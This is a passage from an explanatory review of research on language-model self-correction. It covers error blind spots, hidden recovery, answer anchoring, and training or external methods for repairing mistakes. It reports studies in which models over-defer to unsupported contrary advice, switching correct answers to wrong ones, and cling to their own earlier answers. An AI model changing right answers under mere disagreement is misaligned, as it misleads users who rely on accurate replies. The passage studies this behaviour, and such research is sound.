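| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Recovery is evidently limited both by noticing errors and by continuing correctly afterward, although Theron concludes that repairing errors is not a bottleneck. Even when told which step was faulty, so that it didn't have to notice or locate the error, Phi-4 reached the right answer only 43% of the time on problems it could sometimes solve unaided. The models may also register some errors internally without lowering the percentage they write. Theron didn't check their token probabilities, which might show this.

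Software that watches for errors could supply the missing doubt, but it would sometimes interrupt correct work. Adding doubt pays off only if the share of alarms that are correct exceeds

loss on right steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on right steps)

The threshold is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, for Llama, 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. False alarms also add up over a solution. If the software wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will interrupt about 23% of solutions at least once within five correct steps.

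### The same error in the user's message

Models correct some errors much more readily when the error isn't in their own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's unfinished reply. When the reply already said that 1 + 1 is 3, one model simply ended its turn. When the user's message contained the same sentence, the model corrected it. The size of the effect is

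blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 28% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without a thinking mode was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models could correct many of these errors but normally didn't. Part of the reason may be that a reply looks finished once it has stated its answer, and "Wait" makes it look unfinished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

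Most of these errors were inserted, but Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When those errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error to the user's message therefore helps much less when the model made the error itself, perhaps because the model often lacks the knowledge to get that step right.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

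A model can also reach the right answer without mentioning the error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of four open reasoning models and let them continue. Three of the models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, their thinking ended in a wrong conclusion but their final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it in its thinking in 42.7% of cases on the same problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

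Phan and colleagues attribute the right answers to a hidden ability to detect errors. The simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the answer, as in the silent bypasses described earlier. To rule this out, they hid the question from the model at that point, and the pattern persisted. But the model's thinking may repeat the question's numbers, which would still let it recalculate the answer.

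This kind of recovery is also much rarer when the error is the model's own. Without inserted mistakes, models reasoned wrongly but answered correctly in at most 1.9% of all problems. That figure understates recovery because most problems had no error in the thinking to recover from. When the thinking was wrong, models still answered correctly in 0% to 11% of problems, depending on the model and test.

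Phan and colleagues also calculated the average difference between internal states in runs that recovered and in ordinary correct runs. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's states raised its accuracy after inserted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The benefit was small on ordinary problems. Across four models and four tests, adding the difference raised seven of the 16 scores, lowered two and left seven unchanged.

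### Why models cling to their first answer

Asking a model to reconsider raises a different problem, since its first answer is usually still in the context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured what this does. The experiment has three steps:

1. The model chooses between two possible latitudes for a city, and the experimenters record its confidence from the token probabilities.
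2. A second prompt either shows the model its first answer or replaces that answer with "xx". It also reports advice from another model, along with how often that adviser is right. The advice agrees with the first answer, contradicts it or is blank.
3. The model gives a final answer.

The adviser didn't exist, so the experimenters could set its advice and accuracy freely. Hiding the first answer works only with a language model, because a person would remember it. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often it changed its answer.

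| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Contrary advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All types of advice, with the first answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Showing a model its own first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The answer contained no new evidence, because the same model had produced it from the same question. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size.

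The model did more than copy the earlier answer. When asked to pick the even number out of two, it changed its first answer 74.5% of the time if the experimenters had replaced that answer with the wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time if they had left it alone.

The effect of attribution is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of self-delusion, in which a model treats its own words as if an informed writer had written them. If that were right, another model's answer should influence the model at least as much as its own answer does. But the other model's answer had no measurable effect here, even though it would have been real evidence.

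### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same model overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the odds for its answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. But with the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop of that size would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. When advice supported its answer, its response was close to ideal, at 1.1 times the correct size.

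Even advice no better than a coin toss affected Gemma's answers. When an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer when they could see it, and GPT-4o gave contrary advice too much weight. The experimenters couldn't test o1-preview for this second effect because its token probabilities weren't available. All of these models are now old. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause the overreaction to contrary advice by making models defer to others, but they didn't compare models with and without it.

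A question like "Are you sure?" leaves the first answer visible and also hints that it is wrong. The visible answer biases the model toward keeping it, while the hint biases the model toward changing it, so the outcome can depend more on the wording than on whether the answer was right. Asking the original question again in a new conversation avoids both biases. If the answer has to be in the prompt, presenting it as someone else's helps, and doing so also made models' confidence more accurate in the experiments on overconfidence described earlier. A user who suspects a mistake should give the reason, because models tend to give too much weight to a contrary opinion stated without one.

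Hiding a model's first answer isn't enough to let it recover from an error if the prompt still contains an opposing opinion. Gemma got roughly three quarters of these questions right, but when its first answer was hidden and it received contrary advice, it changed its answer 85% of the time, so many of those changes must have been from right to wrong.

### Training on inserted mistakes

Most worked solutions go straight to the answer, so a model that imitates them gets few examples of recovery. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data for assistants. The median example in five ordinary datasets contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

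An obvious remedy is to add mistakes and corrections to the training solutions. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two toy tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they picked one to four steps and inserted a wrong version of the step, followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", before each one. They trained the models to write the sentence and the right step, but not the mistake.

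Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points in two models and not at all in the third. The models had learned to recognize inserted mistakes, but mostly not the natural ones that models made after training on correct solutions alone:

| Model and task | Inserted mistakes recognized | Natural mistakes recognized |
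|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the model corrected only 40% of the natural mistakes, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake.

The inserted mistakes were realistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication mistakes per model and generated 10,000 artificial versions of the faulty step, which included exact matches for more than 95% of the natural mistakes. But an inserted mistake often replaces a step the model would have got right, so it conflicts with what the model would have written. A natural mistake is the output the model assigns the highest probability, which would explain why the model sometimes repeats it after noting an error.

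*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. After training on responses that begin off topic and then correct themselves, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts succeeded no more often than before.

Tsui got a more encouraging result. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. But the blind spot measures how models handle inserted errors, so this result doesn't show that the training would help with natural ones.

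### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the mistakes in the training data are the model's own. When an attempt goes wrong, recovers and ends with the right answer, the reward makes the whole attempt more likely, including the correction. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to get more of these examples by pairing first and second answers to the same question and favoring pairs in which a wrong answer comes before a right one.

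Kumar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train self-correction in a method called SCoRe. As *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recounts, they found that supervised training on corrections fails in two ways. Models may learn to fix the mistakes in the training data but not their own, or they may write a strong first answer and then barely revise it.

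Reinforcement learning can only strengthen corrections that a model already makes sometimes. The same 2026 paper applied it to models that reason poorly in Korean, then gave them wrong solutions to 200 mathematics problems. The models didn't learn to correct themselves in Korean.

Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning succeeds, but they didn't run it themselves. A direct comparison would require training copies of one model with each method and testing all of them on natural mistakes.

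### Training a model to go back

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) made recovery an explicit action. Their models can write the next step, finish, or go back to a numbered earlier step. During training, a model tries many paths, and an exact checker identifies those that fail. Each failed path becomes an example of going back to the step where that path split from a workable one. When the trained model goes back, the software deletes the abandoned steps from the context and can leave a short note about what failed.

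In the main test, the model must find a path through a network of points. It gets only the moves available from its current point, so a legal move may lead to a dead end several steps later. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

| Task | Model | Trained on correct solutions only | Trained to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 82% |
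| 4×4 sudoku, hardest puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) | Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 50.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives the gain on Blocksworld as 13 points, but its results table shows 21.)

The result on the hidden network is large, but the task itself reveals each dead end, so the model has to choose where to return but doesn't have to notice the error. It returned to exactly the right point 47.7% of the time. On Blocksworld, going back helped with about 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only this model solved. The extra practice during training probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

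Sudoku scores were also lower without the notes about failed paths. Beresnev and colleagues point out that a model with no record of a failed path may take it again. Training longer on failed paths made the returns more precise but usually lowered the number of puzzles solved. The method needs many trial runs and an exact checker, which exists for sudoku but not for most questions people ask an assistant.

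### Repairing a conversation from outside

When a conversation has gone wrong, someone can also change the context. Restarting removes the error along with everything useful. Removing only the faulty part keeps the rest, but someone has to find that part first.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built a system called Loci to do this. It keeps a list of everything the user might want and records which possibilities each exchange ruled out. If the user rejects the assistant's proposal, at least one exchange probably ruled out the right answer. The score of each exchange is

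probability that exchange i was misinterpreted = total probability of the options that exchange i ruled out

Suppose an assistant is looking for a flight, and the user rejects its suggestion. Loci gives a 60% probability to an evening flight that only the exchange about times ruled out, 30% to a flight that only the exchange about airports ruled out, and 10% to a flight that both ruled out. The exchange about times scores 70% (60% + 10%), and the one about airports scores 40% (30% + 10%). The scores can add up to more than 100% because both exchanges may have gone wrong.

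Loci deletes an interpretation with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and keeps one with a low score. Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of Twenty Questions, in which Llama 3.1 8B tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. They counted the additional questions, checks and wrong guesses needed after the first failure:

| Remedy | Inserted misinterpretations | Natural misinterpretations |
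|---|---|---|
| Restart | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Loci, always asking the user | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Loci, always deleting | 30.2 | 11.1 |
| Loci, choosing by score | 10.0 | 8.1 |

Restarting takes so many interactions here because the model has to ask everything again and can make new mistakes while doing so. In dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, where a few questions recover all the requirements, restarting took 3.17 interactions, Loci took 2.63, and always deleting took even fewer. Restarting is therefore reasonable when the user can restate the whole request in one message, but a poor choice when the conversation contains a lot of information that would be hard to gather again.

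The researchers also had Llama rank its own misinterpretations. Recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions with Loci's ranking than with Llama's. The researchers suggest that whatever caused the misinterpretations also impaired Llama's diagnosis. But Loci also calculates a probability for every possible answer, which gives it an advantage over any model that only ranks the exchanges. Having a different model rank the exchanges would show how much of the gap comes from Llama ranking its own misinterpretations.

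Loci relies on the user to notice the failure. It also needs a complete list of what the user might want and assumes the user doesn't change their mind. Nobody can write such a list for an essay or a large program, so the user has to find the faulty turn by rereading the conversation.
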